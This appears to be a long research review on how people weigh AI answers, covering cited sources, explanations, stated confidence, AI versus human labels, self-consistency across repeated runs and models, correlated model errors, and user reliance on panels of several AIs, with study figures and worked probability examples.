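A link to a source makes an answer easier to check by taking the reader to something other than the AI's own text, whereas an explanation adds to the case for the answer. A doctor who opens a cited guideline on anaemia may find a recommendation to look for internal bleeding that the AI's answer omitted.

In the Theta experiment, adding sources to a bare answer raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%. No other addition did both. Sources also raised confidence whether Theta was right or wrong, but by less when it was wrong.

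Most participants, though, never opened a source (189 of 308), while 45 opened at least one every time they could. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source got 37.0% of the questions right, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't and 19.5% when the answer came without sources. Those who opened a source also spent about twice as long on each question, 2.1 minutes compared with 1.1. Because they chose to open the links, they may have been more careful to begin with, so the difference between 37.0% and 24.2% does not isolate the effect of opening a source.

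More surprisingly, 63% of those who opened a source still gave Theta's wrong answer. The links led to whole web pages, so participants had to find the relevant fact and notice that it conflicted with the response. Forty-five people wrote that they had gone against Theta when its sources contradicted its answer. Others said they found an answer more credible simply because it had sources.

Kim and colleagues checked that all the sources were real and relevant, and found them mostly accurate. They warn that fake or broken links would presumably not help and might do harm, by making an answer look better supported to people who never click. How often people checked sources also varied with the setting. In the preliminary study, 16 people used ChatGPT while describing their thoughts to a researcher on a video call, and they checked sources about 64% of the time when sources were provided, compared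 with 26% in the online experiment. A doctor between patients is probably closer to the online participants, although she has far more at stake.

Whether designers should show sources and leave out explanations depends on how often the AI is right. With Theta right half the time, participants got 52.6% of questions right when they saw sources alone, 51.5% with both, 47.7% with explanations alone and 44.5% with neither. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had responded to right and wrong answers just as they did, they would have got 69.2% right with sources alone, 72.1% with explanations alone and 74.2% with both. Assuming the same responses, showing both becomes better than showing only sources once the AI is right more than about 57% of the time, because the extra right answers that people accept outnumber the extra wrong ones. Most of this improvement would come from people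 following Theta more often.

### Contradictions inside an explanation

Some explanations contain contradictions that can alert careful readers to a wrong answer. These appeared in 3 of the 12 wrong explanations and none of the 12 right ones. The wrong response about Brazil began with "yes", then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Another response said that skin contains more water than the lungs, but gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. A third said that the platypus is the only mammal that does not bear live young, but also mentioned echidnas, which lay eggs too. The researchers had not planned these contradictions. ChatGPT produced them when it had to defend a wrong answer.

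Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it did not. They agreed with wrong answers that had no explanation about 73% of the time, so a contradictory explanation was roughly as persuasive as none.

This result is encouraging, but it comes from only three questions. The researchers did not assign contradictions at random, so people may have been readier to doubt the answers to these questions for other reasons. Each of the three explanations also included the fact that settled the question, so participants could have found the right answer there. A contradiction that showed only that the explanation was muddled might have had less effect. No right answer came with a contradiction, so the experiment did not test whether people would also reject right answers that had a slip in the explanation.

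Seven in ten people accepted the wrong answer even though they could also see the right one. The responses were under 180 words and required no special knowledge. A contradiction would be harder to spot between two lab values in a long summary of a patient's history, or between a comment and code forty lines below it.

Contradictions are also an uneven guide. In this set of 24 explanations, a contradiction was a sure sign of a wrong answer. But of the 21 explanations without one, 12 supported right answers, which is 57%. A reader who checked every explanation for contradictions and found none would have moved only from a 50% chance that the answer was right to a 57% chance. (Contradictions between separate answers raise further questions, because a user has to ask more than once to see them.)

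### Fluency and length

Fluency, or how easily a text reads, is a poor sign that an LLM's answer is correct. It can be a reasonable sign of knowledge in human writing, since people who don't understand a subject often struggle to write clearly about it. But Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) point out that an LLM's correct and invented responses can be equally fluent, confident and coherent in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of research on whether users notice false AI answers. The near-identical ratings for Theta's good and bad explanations fit this.

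Software users had the same difficulty with an earlier generation of tools. In *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong*, Khurana, Subramonyam and Chilana (2024) asked 16 people to do tasks in PowerPoint and Excel with two assistants based on GPT-4, one of which could draw on the software's documentation. Experts rated that assistant's PowerPoint instructions 64% accurate, compared with 38% for the other. No participant finished a task, yet 12 considered the assistant with documentation accurate on PowerPoint, and 8 considered the other accurate. Thirteen thought the answers were relevant because the assistants, unlike Siri or a search engine, always gave a reasonable reply to what they typed. When an assistant invented a menu option, more than half of the participants failed to connect the instructions to the software, and several blamed themselves for not finding the option.

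Khurana and colleagues concluded that users did not recognise the difference in accuracy. The gap of 12 to 8 favours the better assistant, but with 16 people it is too small to be statistically reliable. For PowerPoint, 14 people also trusted the better assistant and only 4 trusted the worse one, which was a reliable difference. People may therefore have sensed which assistant was better without being able to tell which of its instructions were wrong. The systems are long out of date, so the accuracy figures no longer describe current assistants, but users could easily still take responsibility for an AI's mistakes.

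Length is hard to separate from content. *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication* compared an AI reply of about 290 words with a human reply of about 55. Three physiotherapists rated the AI's reply higher for comprehensiveness (5 versus 2) and clinical accuracy (3 versus 2). Readers who prefer the longer reply in a comparison like this might be responding to its length, its structure or its better content.

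The Theta experiment has the same ambiguity. Responses were a single sentence without an explanation and a paragraph with one, so part of the apparent effect of explanations may be due to length. Kim and colleagues cite psychological research in which people favoured longer and more detailed explanations. They also suggest that LLMs produce so many of them because developers often train the models on human ratings, and human raters tend to prefer wordy answers. Length cannot explain all the differences in acceptance, because people accepted contradictory and consistent explanations at different rates even though both were paragraphs.

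Longer and more thorough answers can also be wrong. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI generated medical advice* describes an experiment in which lay people found inaccurate AI answers to medical questions as trustworthy as doctors' answers and reported a high tendency to follow the harmful advice in the AI answers. Both the lay participants and the expert raters tended to find AI answers more thorough than doctors' answers. What people say they would do is weaker evidence than what they actually do, but the result suggests that thoroughness does not protect readers from bad advice and may make it easier to accept.

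### Stated confidence

An AI system can show its confidence with a percentage, a phrase such as "I'm not certain", or shading on a chart. This could in theory be the most useful of the features considered here, because it can vary from one answer to the next with the chance of error. Suppose an AI tool gives 100 diagnoses, 80 at 95% confidence and 20 at 60%, and these figures are accurate. About 4 diagnoses in the first group and 8 in the second will be wrong. A doctor who has time to check only 20 diagnoses can catch 8 of the 12 errors by checking the second group, but only two or three by checking 20 at random.

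A general warning applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help users tell which answers to trust. Blanchard and colleagues found that such warnings had weak and mixed effects in the experiments they reviewed. In one, medical students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice about as much whether or not they had seen the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. More specific signals worked better. In another experiment, adjusting an LLM's explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence narrowed the gap between users' confidence and the model's accuracy. Marking the words a model is unsure about has also changed people's behaviour, though Blanchard and colleagues doubt that organisations could easily add this to the tools they offer the public.

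People have to understand the signal for any of this to work. The nurse-scheduling prototype also forecast how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent. One version showed each forecast as a plain line on a chart. Another added a lighter band around the line to show the range of likely values, and a note explained that a wide band meant an uncertain forecast.

Rollwagen and colleagues asked participants which days needed action and which had the most or least uncertain forecasts. They scored each reply from 0 to 1, lowering the score for wrong days chosen and right days missed. Participants who saw the band scored 0.94 when identifying the days needing action, but 0.38 when identifying the days with the least uncertain forecasts of care demand. Many looked for the band's highest or lowest point instead of its width, and kept doing so after reading the note. Some understood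 the band but saw no use for it. One participant asked what to do with the uncertainty, but another said high uncertainty about absences would be a reason to plan for extra staff.

The band also lowered participants' average confidence in their decisions from 5.00 to 3.94 out of 7. People should be less sure of a forecast when they learn that it is uncertain. But these participants often couldn't tell which forecasts were uncertain, and their confidence wasn't reliably related to how well they answered the questions. They seem to have come to doubt the forecasts in general, as they might after a warning, without learning which ones to doubt. Other research has found that people understand such bands without explanation, so the problem may lie partly in this chart or in how rarely ward managers use charts like it.

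### An AI or a human label

Researchers can test the effect of a label by showing everyone the same advice and changing only the name of its source. Because the advice is identical, its correctness can't explain any difference in acceptance. In ordinary use, a label could still be informative if the person knows that the AI or the human specialist is more often right about similar cases.

In a set of experiments, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) gave lay people medical advice and told them that it came from a human doctor, an AI or an AI under human supervision. Participants considered the advice less reliable and less empathetic if they thought an AI was involved at all, and they were less willing to follow it. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, a survey experiment with about 1,500 responses, attributed the same kind of advice to a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. The label accounted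 for only about 3% of the variation in how credible people found the advice, and about 1% in whether they thought the person in the scenario should take it.

Doctors have responded more evenly to AI and human advice. In the X-ray experiment, they were more likely to accept a correct diagnosis when it was labelled as coming from an AI rather than an experienced radiologist. The difference was about 4% for internal and emergency doctors and 3% for radiologists, and was reliable only when the two groups were combined. Doctors rated the quality of the advice almost identically under both labels. Radiologists also felt more confident in their final diagnosis after AI-labelled advice. In an earlier experiment with the same materials, radiologists rated AI-labelled advice lower. The researchers suggest the results may differ because the earlier experiment also included wrong advice.

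In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, doctors rated answers to their own clinical dilemmas in two stages. They first rated answers from three LLMs, knowing which model had written each one. They then rated answers to different questions without knowing whether a model or a human researcher had written them. Their median ratings were similar in both stages. This is weaker evidence about the effect of labels than a randomised experiment would give, because the questions changed along with the labels. The ratings also measured the doctors' satisfaction, not the accuracy of the answers.

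*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty received consultation advice, the kind a hospital doctor requests from a specialist. They rated AI-generated advice as highly as advice from human specialists, and adopted recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed the advice came from. Treating the two sources alike is sensible if they are equally reliable. But if the AI is better than specialists at choosing an antibiotic and worse at deciding who needs surgery, a doctor who does so will follow its advice too often on surgery and too rarely on antibiotics.

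## Is a consistent answer more likely to be correct?

A doctor who doubts an AI tool's diagnosis can ask the same question again, or put it to a different tool. If the second answer matches the first, she has some evidence that the diagnosis is correct, but how much depends on why the two match. The facts of the case may point clearly to one diagnosis, or the same mistake may occur every time. (Whether matching answers persuade people is a separate matter.)

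AI answers can be consistent in at least four ways, and each exposes different errors.

| Consistency | Example | What a check can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one answer | The explanation fits the diagnosis | A conclusion that conflicts with the stated facts | A coherent argument for a wrong conclusion |
| Across repeated runs | One tool suggests anaemia five times out of five | A guess | A mistake that recurs in every run |
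| Across rewordings | The tool still suggests anaemia when the doctor lists the symptoms in another order | An answer that depends on phrasing | A mistake that survives rephrasing |
| Across models | Two different tools suggest anaemia | A mistake peculiar to one model | A mistake that both models make |

A contradiction proves that something is wrong even if nobody knows the right answer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this to find errors without an answer key. They show a model two statements of which exactly one is true, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. But a model that accepts the false statement and rejects the true one is just as wrong, and its answers are consistent. When two models both accepted a false statement in their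 written answers, such contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of these shared errors, while the rest looked like agreement on the truth.

### Why repetition exposes guesses but not stable errors

Self-consistency is the share of repeated AI answers to one question that match the most frequent answer. If a tool suggests anaemia in eight runs out of ten and asthma in two, its self-consistency is 0.8. Runs differ because an LLM picks each word partly at random, choosing more probable words more often. Repeated runs will split if the probability is divided between two diagnoses, and agree if nearly all of it is on one, whether or not that diagnosis is right.

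Suppose someone asks a model a set of questions with two options, five times each. The model is always right on 80% of the questions, always wrong on 10%, and equally likely to pick either option on the remaining 10%.

| Type of question | Share of questions | First answer is right | All five answers match | All five match and are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
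| Always wrong | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Guesses | 10% | 5% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Total | 100% | 85% | 90.6% | 80.3% |

Suppose a model always answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, always gives the same wrong answer to 10, and guesses between two equally likely answers, one of them correct, on the other 10. If each question is asked five times, the five guesses all match only one time in 16, so keeping only the questions with matching answers removes most of the guesses. But it removes none of the questions the model always gets wrong. Five identical answers are therefore right 80.3/90.6 = 88.6% of the time, only slightly more often than a single answer (85%). Even a thousand identical answers would be right only 80/90 = 88.9% of the time.

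It would be a serious mistake to treat the five answers as five independent witnesses. If five people each had an 85% chance of being right, and their errors had nothing to do with one another, then their agreement would be right with probability

0.85⁵ / (0.85⁵ + 0.15⁵) = 99.98%

assuming that both options were equally likely beforehand. The model's five answers are worth far less because the same questions defeat it in every run.

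Disagreement is more informative than agreement in this example. The five answers differ on 9.4% of questions, where every answer is a guess, so the user learns that the chance of a right answer there is 50% rather than 85%. Repeating the question identifies about 4.7 of the 15 wrong first answers in every 100 questions as guesses. The user still has to settle those questions some other way, because the majority of five 50/50 guesses is no more likely to be right than a single guess.

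The result depends heavily on the number of stable errors. If the model were always right on 89% of questions and always wrong on only 1%, five identical answers would be right 98.6% of the time. So a user can't tell from agreement alone how likely an answer is to be correct. To find out, someone has to compare the model's repeated answers with known correct ones.

### How well self-consistency tracks correctness

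Ding (2026) made this comparison in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, an audit published in July 2026. The main part covered three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a model family from April 2025 that was already old by then. Fifty-three people on a graduate computing course asked the models hard science and mathematics questions 50 times each, producing 265,000 answers. The science questions had four options and came from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level test. The table gives the results for the science questions, counting a model as right if its most frequent answer was right.

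| Model | Right on all questions | Share of questions with self-consistency of at least 0.8 | Right on those questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 58% | 59% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 52% |

High self-consistency was a weak sign of correctness for every model. It was weakest for the largest model, which was wrong on 48% of the questions where it was highly consistent, only slightly below its error rate on the whole set. GPT-4.1's answers were so uniform that uniformity was little help in identifying the correct ones. It was consistently wrong on 28% of the science questions for everyone who ran them, compared with 10% in the worked example.

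The audit also included a small check of three Anthropic models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7), which each answered 48 science questions ten times. Sonnet's highly consistent answers were right 80% of the time, compared with 63% for all its answers. For the larger Opus, the figures were 64% and 58%. Self-consistency was therefore a fairly useful sign of correctness for Sonnet but nearly useless for Opus.

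These error rates are not estimates for today's models or for everyday questions. The questions were extremely hard, the answer key was probably wrong for a few of them, and the main tests did not cover models trained to reason at length before answering. The more lasting finding is that two models with similar accuracy can differ a lot in how likely their consistent answers are to be correct.

### What rewording adds

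Repeating a question word for word also repeats anything misleading about how it is presented. Ding tested this by shuffling the answer options of 48 science questions. GPT-4.1 mini chose the same answer in every order for only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 for 56%. Both models chose the last option, D, unusually rarely, regardless of its content. Part of their consistency therefore came from a bias toward certain positions in the list.

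*Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* found a similar gap. When the researchers repeated a prompt exactly, results from the two halves of the repeats had a correlation of 0.98, but results from differently worded prompts had an average correlation of only 0.53. A user who asks the same question five times in the same words would see the high consistency but not how much the results vary with wording.

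The best evidence for current models comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), a test by Google researchers. Its 544 questions are tasks that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They form 136 groups of four closely related questions, which differ in details such as names or layout. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on all 16 tries at a group, four for each question, the average fell to 86%.

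This test measures whether a model is consistently correct. Related questions may have different right answers, so it does not measure whether the model's answers are the same. It also overstates how often models fail on ordinary easy questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model got wrong.

If each try had an independent 97% chance of success, a model would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time. The models managed 86% because their errors were concentrated on particular questions. The strongest, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right at least once in four tries on 97.9% of questions and right all four times on 97.5%, so it was sometimes right and sometimes wrong on only 0.4% of questions. For the weakest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, that figure was 31%. Asking the strongest model again would therefore rarely turn a wrong answer into a right one, but it might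 still expose an error if the wrong answers differed, such as seven mugs on one try and nine on the next.

Changing the question revealed more than repeating it. Among the 12 best models, in most groups where a model failed at all, it failed on only one of the four questions and got the other three right every time. A developer who doubts an answer about one function may therefore learn more by asking about a slightly different function, whose right answer he knows, than by asking about the first one again.

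### When different models make the same mistake

A second model's agreement should be stronger evidence than a repeated answer from the first, because the second model has different training and weaknesses. Models' errors are correlated, however, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the errors were unrelated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, and between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

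*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law? (2026)* found even more overlap. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much independent evidence a group of models provides. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 people. The formula for the number of effective votes is

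effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise it above about 2.6.

All nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and they were right on 90.9% of those. The majority vote was right on only 72% of all items, so unanimity was evidence of correctness. But nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time when they agreed. A user who assumed independence would therefore expect one unanimous answer in 10,000 to be wrong, but about one in 11 was wrong.

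Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. For two models that err on a share p₁ and p₂ of false statements, Gorbett and colleagues give the share that both wrongly accept as

p₁ × p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each wrongly accept 10% of false statements and their errors are unrelated, both will accept 1% of false statements. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will accept 4.2%. Replacing one with a less similar model, so that the correlation falls to 0.26, lowers this to 3.3%. But if the replacement wrongly accepts 15% of false statements, the shared errors rise to 4.3%, about the same as before.

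Their experiments with 15 models gave similar results. They used simple statistical classifiers to read judgements from the models' internal activity, and compared pairs from the same family with pairs from different families. Using different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false statements. With another type of classifier, shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The accuracy of a second model matters at least as much as who made it.

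In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers and found that every model failed on the same 5.2% of the problems. The figure was 7.9% for programming tasks, which Chen graded by running the code. Voting or choosing among the models' answers could not have produced a correct answer in these cases. However, the models may have failed in different ways, in which case comparing their answers would at least have warned the user.

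Consistency is harder to check for code than for multiple-choice questions, because two programs can look different and do the same thing. Running them shows only whether they agree on the inputs tested. If the developer at the online shop had asked three AI tools for his function, all three versions could have passed his two trial runs and still had the same security flaw.

### Repeating a clinical question

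Medical questions put repeatedly to AI systems often have no agreed right answer. For *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) wrote four short cases about decisions on which hospital doctors disagree, such as whether to restart a blood thinner after a bleeding ulcer. Each case required a choice between two actions. They put each case five times to each of six systems available in spring 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenEvidence.

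In 6 of the 24 combinations of system and case, the system gave a different recommendation in two of five runs, which is the most inconsistent that five yes-or-no answers can be. In 12 others, it made the same recommendation all five times. The systems also disagreed with one another in every case, and on the blood thinner they split three against three.

This study does not show which recommendations were wrong. A change of recommendation may simply reflect a close decision, which is useful for a doctor to know and which a single answer would hide. None of the systems stated that the cases were inherently uncertain. OpenEvidence never changed a recommendation, but it was also the only system to omit the patient's stroke risk when it advised restarting the blood thinner. Gemini advised keeping a patient in hospital in all five runs but consistently misapplied the definition of acute kidney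 injury, which is an error in its reasoning whether or not the recommendation was right.

When researchers have an answer key, they can separate errors that a model repeats from guesses. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* tested how well models advise on what care to seek, using 45 cases and ten trials of each.

| | gpt-3.5-turbo | o4-mini-high |
|---|---|---|
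| Right in all ten trials | 18 cases | 21 cases |
| Right in some trials | 5 cases | 20 cases |
| Wrong in all ten trials | 22 cases | 4 cases |

The newer model, o4-mini-high, was much less consistent, but its consistent answers were much more likely to be correct. Of the 25 cases that it got either right every time or wrong every time, it was right in 21 (84%), compared with 18 of 40 (45%) for the older model. The newer model seems to sometimes get right many of the cases that the older one always got wrong. This is an improvement, but it lowers a score that measures only consistency.

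Another clinical study shows why consistency is a poor way to choose between models. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* repeated questions about treatment for 107 patients with cancers of the liver, bile ducts or pancreas. Gemini 3 Pro changed its first recommendation least often, in 12.8% of repeats, and GPT-4o most often, in 30.2%. But GPT-4o agreed with the specialist team on 72.9% of patients and Gemini on 67.3%. That difference is only six patients, and the specialists may have been wrong about some patients, so neither model was clearly better, even though Gemini was more consistent.

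Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, asked older models each diagnostic question 100 times. They measured how similar the answers were in meaning, both when the prompt stayed the same and when it asked for a different style of reasoning. Neither kind of similarity correlated with diagnostic accuracy. Llama 3.2-1B, a very small model, gave the most similar answers across prompts. However, these scores compare whole passages of text, and two long answers can be very similar but end in different diagnoses. The result is therefore weaker evidence about whether a repeated diagnosis is correct.

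### Consistent answers and the reasons given for them

A doctor may want to know both whether an answer is right and whether its explanation is what researchers call faithful, meaning that the stated reasons are the ones that produced the answer. A model can give an unfaithful explanation for a right answer, or accurately describe the reasoning that led it to a wrong one.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) tested six models on 150 medical exam questions to see whether the models' stated reasons affected their answers, a property called faithfulness. Each model answered a question and named the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then removed one named concept from the question and asked again. A concept passed the test if removing it changed the answer. Only 23.3% of the named concepts passed, and fewer passed when the model answered more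 consistently (a correlation of −0.47).

In the same study, however, the models with more consistent answers were generally more accurate. MedGemma gave its usual answer in 96% of runs and was 87% accurate, while OpenBioLLM did so in 73% and was 55% accurate.

The negative correlation should be interpreted cautiously, even as a finding about reasons. A model that alternates between two answers will sometimes change its answer after a concept is removed simply because it was asked again, and the test counts that change as evidence of faithfulness. Conversely, when a case has several clear signs of one disease, the model may give the same answer with any one sign removed, even if it used them all.

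Bolla and colleagues also warn against relying on agreement between models. The models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they named. Each model's own lists of concepts also overlapped by only about 3% to 13% between runs, so the low overlap between models may reflect how loosely they name their reasons and is not good evidence that they reasoned differently.

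A related check is to have a model assess its own work. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models to produce something with a given property, such as a valid example of a medical concept, and then to judge whether it had that property. Models whose judgements more often matched their own output also reproduced more of a set of clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. This is an association across ten models and doesn't prove that consistency causes mistakes. A plausible reason is that a model with a mistaken idea of a disease will apply that idea both when writing advice and when checking it. A coding agent that reviews its own code change could approve a flaw for the same reason.

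### A certificate for one recommendation

Most of these studies rate models. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) instead rates a single recommendation, for decisions where nobody has a right answer to compare it with. Its reliance certificate tests how much the question can change before the recommendation reverses. The certificate has four tiers, illustrated here with the question of whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students.

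| Tier | What changes | Example | Result if the recommendation reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing; the model answers ten more times | The same question | No Warrant |
| T1 | The presentation, but not the decision | Which of the two is *worse* for college students? | No Warrant |
| T2 | The situation becomes narrower | Engineering students | Conditional Warrant |
| T3 | The situation becomes broader, or shifts to a related one | High-school students | Basic Warrant |

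A recommendation that passes all four tiers receives Strong Warrant. The rule is strict, because a single reversal fails a tier. A model that recommends the laptop in 95% of runs has only a 60% chance of recommending it ten times in a row.

A user can learn from the result what to find out next. If the family doctor's tool recommended iron tablets but reversed its advice for patients with a recent change in bowel habits, she would know to ask about that. The result is more useful than a general confidence score, and the two often differ. One model gave 100% confidence in its answer about how many concert tickets an artist should prefer to sell, but the answer failed both T0 and T1.

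To test the certificate, Vardi and Sedoc first asked human raters to check 24 reworded questions, and the raters agreed that 23 had the intended relation to the original. On 40 questions prepared with experts' help, ten for each level of warrant, average certificate results rose in the expected order for all six models, and clearly so for five. However, only 30% to 60% of results matched the intended level exactly. On another 100 questions, recommendations with stronger certificates tended to concern choices on which people agreed more, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.59 for six of seven models.

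Agreement among people does not establish correctness either, and the 100 questions deliberately had no checkable answer. The closest thing to a test of correctness was a set of 30 expert questions for which the experts had named the better option. Every recommendation above No Warrant on these questions matched the experts' choice. This is encouraging, but the questions were few and the experts had designed them to have a defensible answer.

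Passing the tiers can't establish that a recommendation is true, because a model can be consistently wrong. In the worked example, the model would pass T0 on every question that it always gets wrong, and it would also pass T1 if the mistake didn't depend on wording. A false belief that the model applied in every situation would even receive Strong Warrant. Failing doesn't prove that a recommendation is wrong either, since it may vary when two options are almost equally good.

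The certificate also depends on which variations someone tries. Vardi and Sedoc had an LLM write eight narrower and eight broader or related versions of each question, and they point out that missing variations can only make a recommendation look better supported than it is. For example, the doctor's tool might recommend iron tablets for patients of eight different ages and occupations without anyone asking about a change in bowel habits. Vardi and Sedoc therefore suggest that organisations use specialist knowledge to choose the variations and let decision-makers add their own.

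## How do people respond when AI answers agree or conflict?

When two AI tools suggest the same diagnosis, a doctor will probably feel surer of it. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) gives two reasons why people move towards a majority. They may assume that the others are more likely to be right (informational conformity), or go along to gain acceptance or avoid friction (normative conformity). In Solomon Asch's classic demonstration of conformity, people made an easy visual judgement after everyone around them had given the same wrong answer. On average, they gave that wrong answer too in 37% of trials.

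People don't need a chatbot's acceptance, so the informational reason for conforming probably matters more with AI. It is a good reason to accept an answer that several AIs agree on if they are reasonably accurate and make their errors independently.

### When agreement is good evidence

Suppose several advisers answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, then

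odds that the majority is right = (0.7 / 0.3)^(votes for − votes against)

The chance that the majority is right depends only on its margin of votes. Three votes to none gives odds of 12.7 to 1, or a 93% chance. Four to one has the same margin, so the chance is the same. Three to two gives 70%, the same as for a single adviser. If each adviser were right only half the time, the odds would stay at 1 to 1 however many agreed.

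The user's own judgement is also evidence. If a user who is right 64% of the time disagrees with all three advisers, the advisers still have an 88% chance of being right. But if they split two to one against her, the majority has only a 57% chance of being right, so she loses little by keeping her answer. Real AI systems share many errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than these figures suggest.

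### Panels of one, three and five AIs

In a study published in March 2026, Tsuchiya and Baba tested how people use such panels. They recruited 260 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site and gave each 50 cases from one of three tasks. Participants predicted whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year in the 1990s, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again. For each case, they made a prediction, read advice from one, three or five AIs with a short explanation from each, and then made a final prediction.

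The AIs were small statistical models, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations. Each model was right on 35 of the 50 cases, but they differed in which cases they got wrong. Participants answered correctly about 64% of the time before seeing any advice.

People were more accurate with advice from three AIs than from one in two of the tasks. Their average accuracy on the income task was 73.7% with three AIs and 70.6% with one, and their median accuracy on the dating task was 68% with three and 64% with one. The number of AIs made no reliable difference to accuracy on the reoffending task. Five AIs were no better than three in any task.

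The switch rates in the table count switches to the majority's answer. The second column gives the chance that the majority would be right if the AIs' errors were unrelated.

| Panel's vote | Majority right, if errors were unrelated | Switched: income | Switched: reoffending | Switched: dating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 0 | 93% | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| 2 to 1 | 70% | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| 5 to 0 | 99% | 88% | 67% | 65% |
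| 4 to 1 | 93% | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 3 to 2 | 70% | 30% | 21% | 28% |

Participants clearly responded to the margin. They also seem to have given a lone dissenter too much weight, since they switched less often at four to one than at three to none, although the margin is three in both cases. This comparison is only suggestive, because different people saw the two panel sizes and the AIs' errors were not really independent.

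Consensus raised RAIR and lowered RSR in every task with three AIs.

| Task | RAIR, 3 to 0 | RAIR, 2 to 1 | RSR, 3 to 0 | RSR, 2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Reoffending | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Dating | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.65 |

RAIR and RSR add up to between 0.91 and 1.11 in all six conditions, so participants had little ability to tell a right majority from a wrong one once they knew the vote. They did follow unanimous panels more often than split ones, which helped because unanimous panels were more often right.

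After seeing three AIs agree, participants became more accurate in their predictions about reoffending and dating, but not about income, where they followed the consensus most often. Tsuchiya and Baba suggest that participants' income predictions were already accurate in these cases. The published averages also imply that when a participant disagreed with three unanimous AIs about income, the AIs were right only about half the time, presumably because people and AIs agreed on the easy cases and disagreed on the difficult ones. A consensus that is usually right can therefore still be a poor reason for someone who disagrees with it to change their mind.

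The income task also had the most overreliance. When all three AIs were wrong, participants who were right at first gave up their answer 79% of the time. By contrast, in the reoffending task, a unanimous panel of five AIs was right in most of its disagreements with participants, but participants followed it in only 68% of the cases where it was right. Tsuchiya and Baba think people saw the AIs as knowledgeable about income but hesitated to let them decide a defendant's future.

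Accuracy rose in all three tasks when panels split two to one or four to one, but in none of them when panels split three to two. Some participants wrote that disagreement confused them. Confidence rose after unanimous advice and generally fell when the vote was close.

In a follow-up with 88 more people, the researchers gave three AIs human faces, names and a conversational tone. This did not change how often participants relied on them, which is consistent with the influence being mainly informational. However, some participants mentioned feeling pressure, and one described an AI called William as "a bit pushy".

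The researchers did not randomly assign whether the AIs agreed, and the cases on which they agreed may have differed from the others in ways that participants could see for themselves. These differences may explain part of the apparent effect of consensus.

### What a dissenting second opinion does

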